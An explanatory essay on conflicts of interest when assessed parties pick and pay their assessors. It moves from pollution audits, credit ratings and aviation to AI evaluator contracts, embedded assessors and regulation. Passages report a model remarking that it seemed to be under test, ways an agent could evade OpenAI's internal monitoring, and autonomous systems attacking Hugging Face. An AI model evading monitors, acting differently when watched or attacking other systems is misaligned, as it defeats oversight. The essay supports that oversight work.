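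In the first of two studies, auditors filed a favourable report 74 per cent of the time when the firm had chosen and paid them, 60 per cent when it only paid them, and 64 per cent when it did neither. The researchers found no sign that payment alone made auditors lenient. In the second study the rates were 69, 64 and 62 per cent, in the same order, and this smaller gap could have been due to chance. A difference remained in the cases where the evidence pointed most strongly to bad practices, which are the cases an audit most needs to catch.

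The auditors reported more favourably on the firms that chose them than they believed was accurate; they had not convinced themselves that the firms were good. This leniency was concentrated among auditors who felt obliged to the firm. Firms also sought lenient auditors. Those who had given favourable reports more than 80 per cent of the time were picked in 65 per cent of rounds, compared with 34 to 42 per cent for stricter auditors.

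People playing for tokens may behave differently from professionals who could lose their licence. The experiment also had no group in which the firm chose the auditor without paying, so it can't show whether leniency requires the firm to do both.

### Issuer-paid credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors used to pay for these opinions, but the big agencies began charging the borrowers, or issuers, instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

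*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save the issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Because the study used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark, a general improvement in the bond market cannot explain the rise.

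Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that once issuers paid for an agency's ratings, those ratings became better and earlier predictors of default relative to the other agency's. The proposed reason is that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information. If so, the tie that threatens an assessor's independence may also give it better access to information, and cutting that tie completely could leave the assessor impartial but poorly informed.

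More recent evidence is less favourable to the agencies. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Under one of Disney's loans, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in any quarter was 26 per cent lower, which would not happen if agencies considered only credit risk.

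Borrowers who expect to do well may accept harsher terms, so Herpfer and Maturana compared different moments in the life of the same loan, after its terms were fixed, and still found the effect. It was stronger for clients likely to bring the agency more profit. They found no sign that it weakened after S&P and Moody's renewed their commitment to quality in large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

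The bias cost some audiences more than others. Banks that made the loans had apparently noticed the agency's conflict of interest, because they charged more where it was greater. They were also more likely to sell those loans. Buyers such as mutual funds, which tend to know less than the banks, demanded much less compensation for the conflict.

Making the audience pay would not necessarily solve the problem. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment which found that raters paid by investors may lean towards ratings that suit their clients' existing investments, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. An army that has already announced a drone programme might put similar pressure on a laboratory it hires.

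### Factory audits

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows that the standard prohibited.

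Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid and 5.9 when the supplier or its agent did, a drop of 8 per cent. The study compared audits of the same supplier, so permanent differences between suppliers cannot explain the drop.

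Other factors had effects of about the same size. Teams that included women reported 6 or 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and teams with a member who had audited the supplier before reported 4 per cent fewer. Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no second measurement of conditions in the factories, so they could not rule out that conditions were slightly better during the audits that suppliers paid for, although managers at the auditing company said that violation rates did not determine who paid. The data also show who paid the auditor but not how much say the supplier had in choosing one.

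Auditors' accounts suggest that a count of reported violations misses part of the problem. Several told Human Rights Watch (2022) that they felt more pressure when suppliers appointed and paid them. Pressure to cut costs also limited their time to interview workers away from the factory, where people could speak safely. Human Rights Watch also reports that clients asked some auditors to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. People relying on those reports did not learn about dangers the client knew of.

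### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assessor can also be an employee of the company being assessed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to check compliance on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The Democratic majority staff of the House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing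 survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Investigators examined the case because two aircraft had crashed, so it cannot show how often delegation fails. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and manufacturers' engineers often understand a design better than the agency's engineers do.

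Independent staff would not have been enough either. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training airline pilots needed. Boeing had neither chosen nor paid the group's members, who worked for the FAA and had no stake in Boeing's sales, but they relied on Boeing to tell them how MCAS worked, which allowed the company to mislead them.

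### Contracts between AI companies and their assessors

Outside assessors of advanced AI models seldom face a choice as crude as the Gujarat auditors faced, between an honest reading and an invented one. Their position depends more on the terms on which a company admits them. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 companies and assessors almost always negotiated confidential contracts covering what the assessor would examine, what access it would have and what it could publish. Regulators and the public rarely saw the terms. A reader of a system card's short account of outside testing therefore could not tell whether the assessor had looked for a problem and found none, or had never been able to look.

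Assessors rarely got a model more than a few weeks before its launch and often had only days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. Most could only query the model. They seldom saw its training data, its internal workings or even basic documents about how the company trained it, though developers say they rely on such information to judge their own safeguards.

Ordinary technical problems took up some of that time. Companies limited how many questions an assessor could send, and sometimes updated a model mid-test, which made the earlier results useless. When its servers were busy, a company might substitute a weaker version of the model without saying so. Companies also often would not promise to keep the assessors' test questions out of future training data, and a model trained on those questions may pass the next test without being any safer.

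Some of the paper's contributors work for METR or Apollo Research, which both evaluate models for developers, so they know these conditions firsthand. Separate statements support their account. METR said it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around the model. In later assessments, METR reviewed Mythos 5.1 in ten business days, and SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days.

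Publication rights varied between contracts. When METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, and said this was not true of the other reports on its website. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testing without naming the testers. This makes it hard to ask the testers what they found or whether they may discuss it.

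Companies have good reasons for some of this control, since a report may contain dangerous details or factual errors. But a company can protect its secrets without having the final say on everything. For example, in 2025 METR read the full version of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, so it could say publicly whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

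The more basic problem is that a company can decline to invite an assessor back. Brundage and colleagues warn that, because developers take part voluntarily, assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access to future models. They do not document a case in which an assessor softened a report for this reason, and such a case would be hard to detect from outside because the contracts and early drafts are confidential. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models limits companies' freedom a little by requiring signatories to obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026.

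These descriptions predate the late-2026 arrangements that placed assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The next section covers those arrangements and proposals to change who pays.

### How far the pollution comparison holds

Most private evaluators of advanced AI models are non-profits that get much of their funding from philanthropists. Some accept payment from AI companies. METR says it takes none for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. An assessor with outside funding can survive losing a client, whereas a small audit firm in Gujarat might not. The outside-funded assessor also has a reputation to protect among funders and researchers who want it to find problems.

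Even when an assessor refuses a fee, the company still decides whether to invite METR, Apollo Research or nobody. Pensamiento and Valdés did not test this arrangement. Access to the next model may also matter as much to such an assessor as a fee, since it cannot do its main work without that access. A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant could look for another among hundreds, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Companies also depend on assessors to some extent, because there are few respected ones and a company that dropped one after a critical report would have to explain why. No study has measured which pressure is stronger.

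A non-profit may also have less money than a paid auditor. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20, and say that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing power and staff of the companies they assess. An important part of the Gujarat reform was paying auditors enough to do the work. An assessor that takes no money from the company needs another source of funding for a thorough assessment.

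The comparison is weakest on measurement. A back-checker in Gujarat could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and, if the readings repeatedly differed by a wide margin, conclude that the auditor was at fault. There is no agreed way to measure misalignment. Two competent teams may design different tests of whether a model hides its aims and reach different answers, and nobody can say which team was lenient. It would therefore be hard to pay assessors for accuracy, or even to detect bias by comparing their results with the truth, as Duflo and colleagues did.

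The subject of an assessment may also behave differently when it is being assessed. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research had a few days with early versions of the model in late January 2026 and found that the model's outputs often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take too long. With more time Apollo might have designed a better test, so the short access window limited its work more than it would have limited a measurement of smoke emissions.

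Some claims about AI are easier to check independently. Records can show whether a safeguard blocked a particular request, and another team could repeat a random sample of the 6,500 requests that Trajectory Labs sent to Fable 5.1. Repeating requests or auditing the company's test log would catch false or selective reporting, but neither could show that the tests would reveal a scheming model.

Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator could shut a plant down, though plants slightly over the limit still changed little. An AI company that receives a critical assessment before launch usually decides for itself whether to delay the release.

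## Arrangements that make assurance answer to someone else

A company can control what an assessor examines and what the public sees even when someone else chooses or pays the assessor. For example, if an army picks the laboratory to test its drone tool, the vendor might still deny the laboratory access to the training data. During 2026, the leading AI companies gave up some of this control, and governments claimed some of it.

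### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits of AI developers by how much the auditor relies on the company's honesty. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access | What the auditor assumes about the company | What the audit can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months of querying one system, plus some internal documents | Its statements are largely true | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
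| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months with test logs, internal records and staff, and a partial view inside the system | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years of access to all models, decisions and internal messages about safety | It may hide things, but the auditor's monitoring still works | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
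| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous access, including surprise inspections of buildings and hardware | It may be trying hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In an AAL-1 audit of the drone vendor, a laboratory would query the tool for a few weeks and accept what the vendor said about the training data. At AAL-2, the laboratory would rerun a sample of the vendor's tests, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. It would also confirm that the army had received the same version. The AAL-2 checks could expose a vendor that had published only its best results, but probably not one that kept a second, secret set of records.

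At AAL-3, someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 borrows from arms control verification. Several independently selected teams would examine the company, and staff could earn a bounty for reporting computing power that the company had not declared. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

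They judged in January that companies could already undergo AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. AAL-4 needs hardware that can prove which computations it has run, even to someone who suspects its owner of tampering with it.

The higher levels also cover more of the company. A developer runs many models, including internal versions with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the product on sale. An audit of the product could correctly find it well controlled but miss a more dangerous model that only staff use.

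If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Grossman and Milgrom gave buyers similar advice about silent sellers. An auditor can follow this advice more easily than a buyer can, because the auditor knows which requests the company turned down.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

An embedded assessor works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Apollo Research argues for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), citing an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before there was a final version of the model, so testing that version could not have caught it. Developers also use models internally before release, when outside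 testers usually haven't seen them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for every leading developer to admit embedded assessors, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on these terms. The team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

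METR had by then spent two months on its first assessment of this kind, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free. The work resembled an AAL-2 audit in length and access, but it covered one question rather than the whole company.

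The published result is hard to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they don't with most system cards.

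METR's access nevertheless showed that Anthropic's own publication had obscured how much the company thought AI was speeding up its research. In August the company told the public that AI was doing so, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

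A doubling matters because Anthropic's framework uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish the disagreement. This is only one case, but it shows an assessor with no legal powers contradicting the company it assessed on a question the company would rather have settled itself.

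Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has too few people, some of them have close friends at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. METR had disclosed these ties itself, but Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, as Gyges points out, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's November review is some evidence that the friendships have not made it lenient. The objections about staffing and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement still hold.

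Anthropic's second embedded assessor is commercial. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

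### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. This would have been a large change. As recently as June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes what each will do:

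- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and earns rewards. OpenAI selected the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it.
- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
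- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training and help to fix faults.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the job looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This kind of help may well make models safer, but it gives the public little to rely on.

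Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain directly to that committee.

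Because of the committee's role, OpenAI's managers cannot keep a bad finding to themselves. But committee members are only partly outsiders, since they sit on the foundation's board and have duties to it. The pilot also lasts just six weeks. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, which an audit of public products would overlook, but it may not publish results about such models.

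*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a four-month pilot with OpenAI by a team of six from Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. It may also ask Apollo to delay publication. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so.

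These rules would do little to hide a fault that shows up in a log, but they could help hide one that only a worried engineer knows about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

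Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

Even limited access for outside researchers can lead a company to change its practices. In 2026, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways an agent could evade it, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

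Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing models for misalignment is premature, because companies seldom make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Financial auditors, by contrast, work from accounting rules that took decades to develop. Cotra fears that standards cannot develop if outsiders have to rely on judgements whose evidence they cannot see, which is a strong objection to redactions as heavy as those in METR's November assessment.

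Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer, in which the developer states its safety claims first and the assessor then tries to verify or falsify them. In the pilot at OpenAI, which follows this pattern, one of the four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One confirmed attempt would refute that claim, but a search that found none would support it only to the extent that the search could have detected them.

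### Three dismissals

On 9 October, a month before the pilots, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

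The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher might break a rule on confidential information while telling an assessor something it needed to know. Whatever the reason, colleagues who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably now say less. The list of approved employees makes the limits clearer, but OpenAI draws it up.

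The law gives such employees only limited protection. California protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter, but outside assessors are not among the listed recipients.

### What the public rules require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet them. The code requires independent evaluation of each such model, but a provider can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the provider searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no suitable evaluator. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

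California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier California bill would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53, does not require an outside audit either.

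| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Expected, with exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose it | Optional |
| Who receives reports | The EU's AI Office gets a detailed report on each model | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services gets incident reports |
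| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

Under all three, the developer chooses and usually pays any assessor. The main change is who else receives information. The AI Office gets any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, along with the developer's reasons for choosing them. The office could therefore notice if a company dropped its most critical assessor. The public receives at most a summary of the developer's report.

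California's rule on internal use covers unreleased models, whereas Transluce may not publish results about them. But the state receives a summary written by the developer, normally every three months, and is not required to have anyone check it. Companies are also combining their paperwork. OpenAI, for example, uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its compliance document for both California and the EU.

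The most direct commitment to outside audits is a voluntary American one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

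The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they know the standards. Starting early may make sense because good auditors are scarce, but a company could also sign a narrow contract and later argue that the contract meets the accord. OpenAI already presents its embedded pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Whether the audits amount to more than an auditee-pays arrangement will depend on whether the standards require auditors to report to anyone besides their client.

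### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government has concentrated on helping buyers tell good assessors from bad ones. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* considered three ways to do this. A professional register would list individuals with suitable training who had agreed to a code of conduct. Certification of methods would approve a particular procedure, such as a test for bias in image classifiers. Accreditation of firms would extend what UKAS already does for certifiers by checking whether a company is competent to offer a service.

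Certification and accreditation need an agreed standard to check against, and for much AI assurance none exists. The government therefore favoured starting with the assessors. It convened a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, then a description of the skills assessors need, and to work out what information they should be able to get from companies. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance tools. A year later, techUK reported that the consortium was still drafting the code. A professional register might follow, but there isn't yet one from which an incompetent AI assessor could be removed.

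A register could make an assessor more willing to resist a client. An engineer who might lose the right to practise has a reason to refuse when a vendor asks for a favourable report, and can give the vendor that reason. But the same threat did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them, and the roadmap still lets clients choose and pay their assessors.

The government also wants assurance to grow as an industry. In November 2024 it counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists, and estimated that the market could be worth £6.53 billion in 2035. Less than a year later, the roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion. A forecast that nearly triples so quickly reflects ambition more than demand. Revenue is also a poor measure of success for this purpose, because vendors buy much of the assurance and may spend most on whatever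 helps them sell.

### Insurers, levies and regulators

An insurer that covers an AI company loses money when something goes wrong, so it has a reason to hire a strict assessor. Fire insurers helped pay for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks from developers that sell to the public sector. They also want governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude such risks from ordinary policies. Two contributors to their paper work for the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from these changes.

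Insurance works less well for very large harms because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose an insurer earns 1 unit for covering the drone vendor and would pay at most 50 if the tool proved unsound. By the earlier formula, its threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If an unsound tool could do 10,000 units of damage, people who stood to gain 1 unit from it should accept no more than a 0.01 per cent chance that it is unsound, but the insurer's threshold would still be 2 per cent. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms such as faulty medical advice better than catastrophes, where the insurer bears nearly as little of the loss as the vendor does.

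Under a levy, every large developer would pay a fixed charge into a fund and an independent body would assign the assessors, so developers would no longer choose the assessors they pay for. The sums look affordable. The $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture comes to $200 million a year, which would cover 40 AAL-3 audits at $5 million each, though finding 40 competent teams would be much harder than finding the money.

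American accounting already has part of this system. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and is funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. The levy pays for oversight of audit firms, but listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

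Levies can also fail if the companies that pay them can choose their regulator. Before the financial crisis, an American lender could choose its federal supervisor by changing its type of charter, and each agency depended on fees from the firms it supervised. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2011 that Washington Mutual had supplied more than a tenth of the Office of Thrift Supervision's income. The agency repeatedly found serious problems at the bank and did little about them. The bank collapsed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

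A regulator could instead choose the assessor and pay from public funds. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The developer would then no longer control the scope, the payment or the choice of assessor. The Commission can use this power only when it has insufficient information or is investigating a serious risk, so most models will reach the market without such an evaluation.

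Public bodies also answer to ministers and legislators. The Pentagon's operational testing office lost about half its posts within a year of an order from the official whose weapons it tests. Funding from a levy did not protect the accounting board either. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it, although the measure failed in the Senate, and the new chairman of the agency that oversees it asked the board's head to resign. A government can also be too hostile to a company. The administration that will settle the accord's minimum standards is still in court with Anthropic, one of the six companies that must meet them.

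This objection is stronger against relying on any single payer than against public money. A company may want to suppress a finding that would delay a sale, and a government may want to suppress one that would delay a weapon, but they will not always want to suppress the same finding. The AI Office, a state agency in California and a non-profit with philanthropic funding each face different pressures. If more than one of them has seen the evidence, one could reveal a danger that another plays down.

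## Does vendor-driven assurance miss catastrophic and misalignment risk?

Critics of vendor-driven assurance complain that vendors examine the wrong risks, judge the right ones too leniently, and do not change what they do when results are bad. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a company could deserve one and not the others.

| Complaint | What would support it | What would count against it |
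|---|---|---|
| Coverage: vendors examine the wrong risks | Vendors and the assessors they admit rarely test for catastrophic or misalignment risk, or leave out the places where it would arise | They test for these risks regularly, including in models that only staff use |
| Leniency: vendors go easy on the right risks | When an outsider examines the same behaviour, the vendor's verdict is usually milder | The verdicts usually match, or the vendor's is harsher |
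| Effect: bad results change nothing | Vendors release models on schedule, with the same safeguards, after bad results | Bad results delay releases, narrow access or change the model |

Companies publish the tests they ran but seldom mention the ones they decided against, which makes coverage look better than it is. The public evidence may also understate the effect of testing, because a model that a company abandons after a bad test never gets a system card.

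### The externality argument

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $1 million test would reveal the fault in time to fix it. Preventing the damage is worth $10 million on average, so the test is worth running. But a bank that would bear $10 million of the damage gains only $1,000 on average from the test, so it will not insist on it. Even if every victim were a customer, each would do better by letting the others pay, and many victims would not be customers.

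Liability law is meant to close this gap by making the company pay for the damage, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the vendor is worth $5 billion, that cap limits its expected loss to $500,000. The test costs twice that, so even full liability would give the vendor no financial reason to run it. Victims would also have to prove which model harmed them, which could be difficult after an epidemic or a cyberattack.

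The argument gets weaker as companies grow. A vendor worth $200 billion could lose the full $100 billion, so it would find the test cheap. The argument therefore applies mainly to smaller developers and to disasters that no company could pay for. In the acceptance threshold, a vendor's possible loss, L, cannot exceed the value of everything the vendor owns, however much harm the disaster does to others.

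### Why vendors might look anyway

Brundage and colleagues observe that competition, reputation and the law already push most leading developers to do some safety testing. They also describe commercial aviation, where few people would fly if flying were dangerous. This has aligned the industry's interests well with the public's and produced an exceptional safety record. But the likely victims of a plane crash are the airline's own customers, and everyone soon learns who built the aircraft. An AI model could harm people who never used it and don't know which company to blame.

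Concern for reputation can also make companies less open. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies that report safety incidents may face a press backlash, which gives them a reason to obscure later incidents.

Many employees take the danger seriously for reasons other than profit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). He thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Staff who hold such views will look hard for misalignment, but they may lack the power to delay a product.

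Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but only up to the policy limit. Fear of government action may be a stronger motive for testing. Jones reports that in the summer of 2026, the US Department of Commerce raised concerns that users could bypass the guardrails on an earlier generation of Mythos, and the Trump administration temporarily banned its export. A vendor that can lose foreign customers this way has a reason to test its guardrails even if nobody is ever harmed. But guardrails mainly stop people from misusing a model. If officials worry mostly about misuse, fear of government action will do less to encourage tests for misalignment.

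### What outside assessments cover

Vendor-driven assurance covers at least some catastrophic and misalignment risks. A January 2026 survey by Brundage and colleagues found that assessments in which developers gave outsiders non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. All of these could contribute to a catastrophe, and deception is one of the main signs of misalignment. If vendors had wanted to steer assessors towards harmless subjects, the assessments would have concentrated on other topics.

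The survey did find large gaps within those subjects. Assessors usually could not examine a company's internal processes or the models used only by its staff, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. Few outsiders had examined whether safeguards were sufficient against a clearly defined threat. For example, testing one conversation at a time would miss a criminal who split a harmful job into innocent-looking requests and sent them from several accounts. Companies also made claims too vague to verify, so assessors mostly measured models' behavior and seldom confirmed or refuted specific safety claims.

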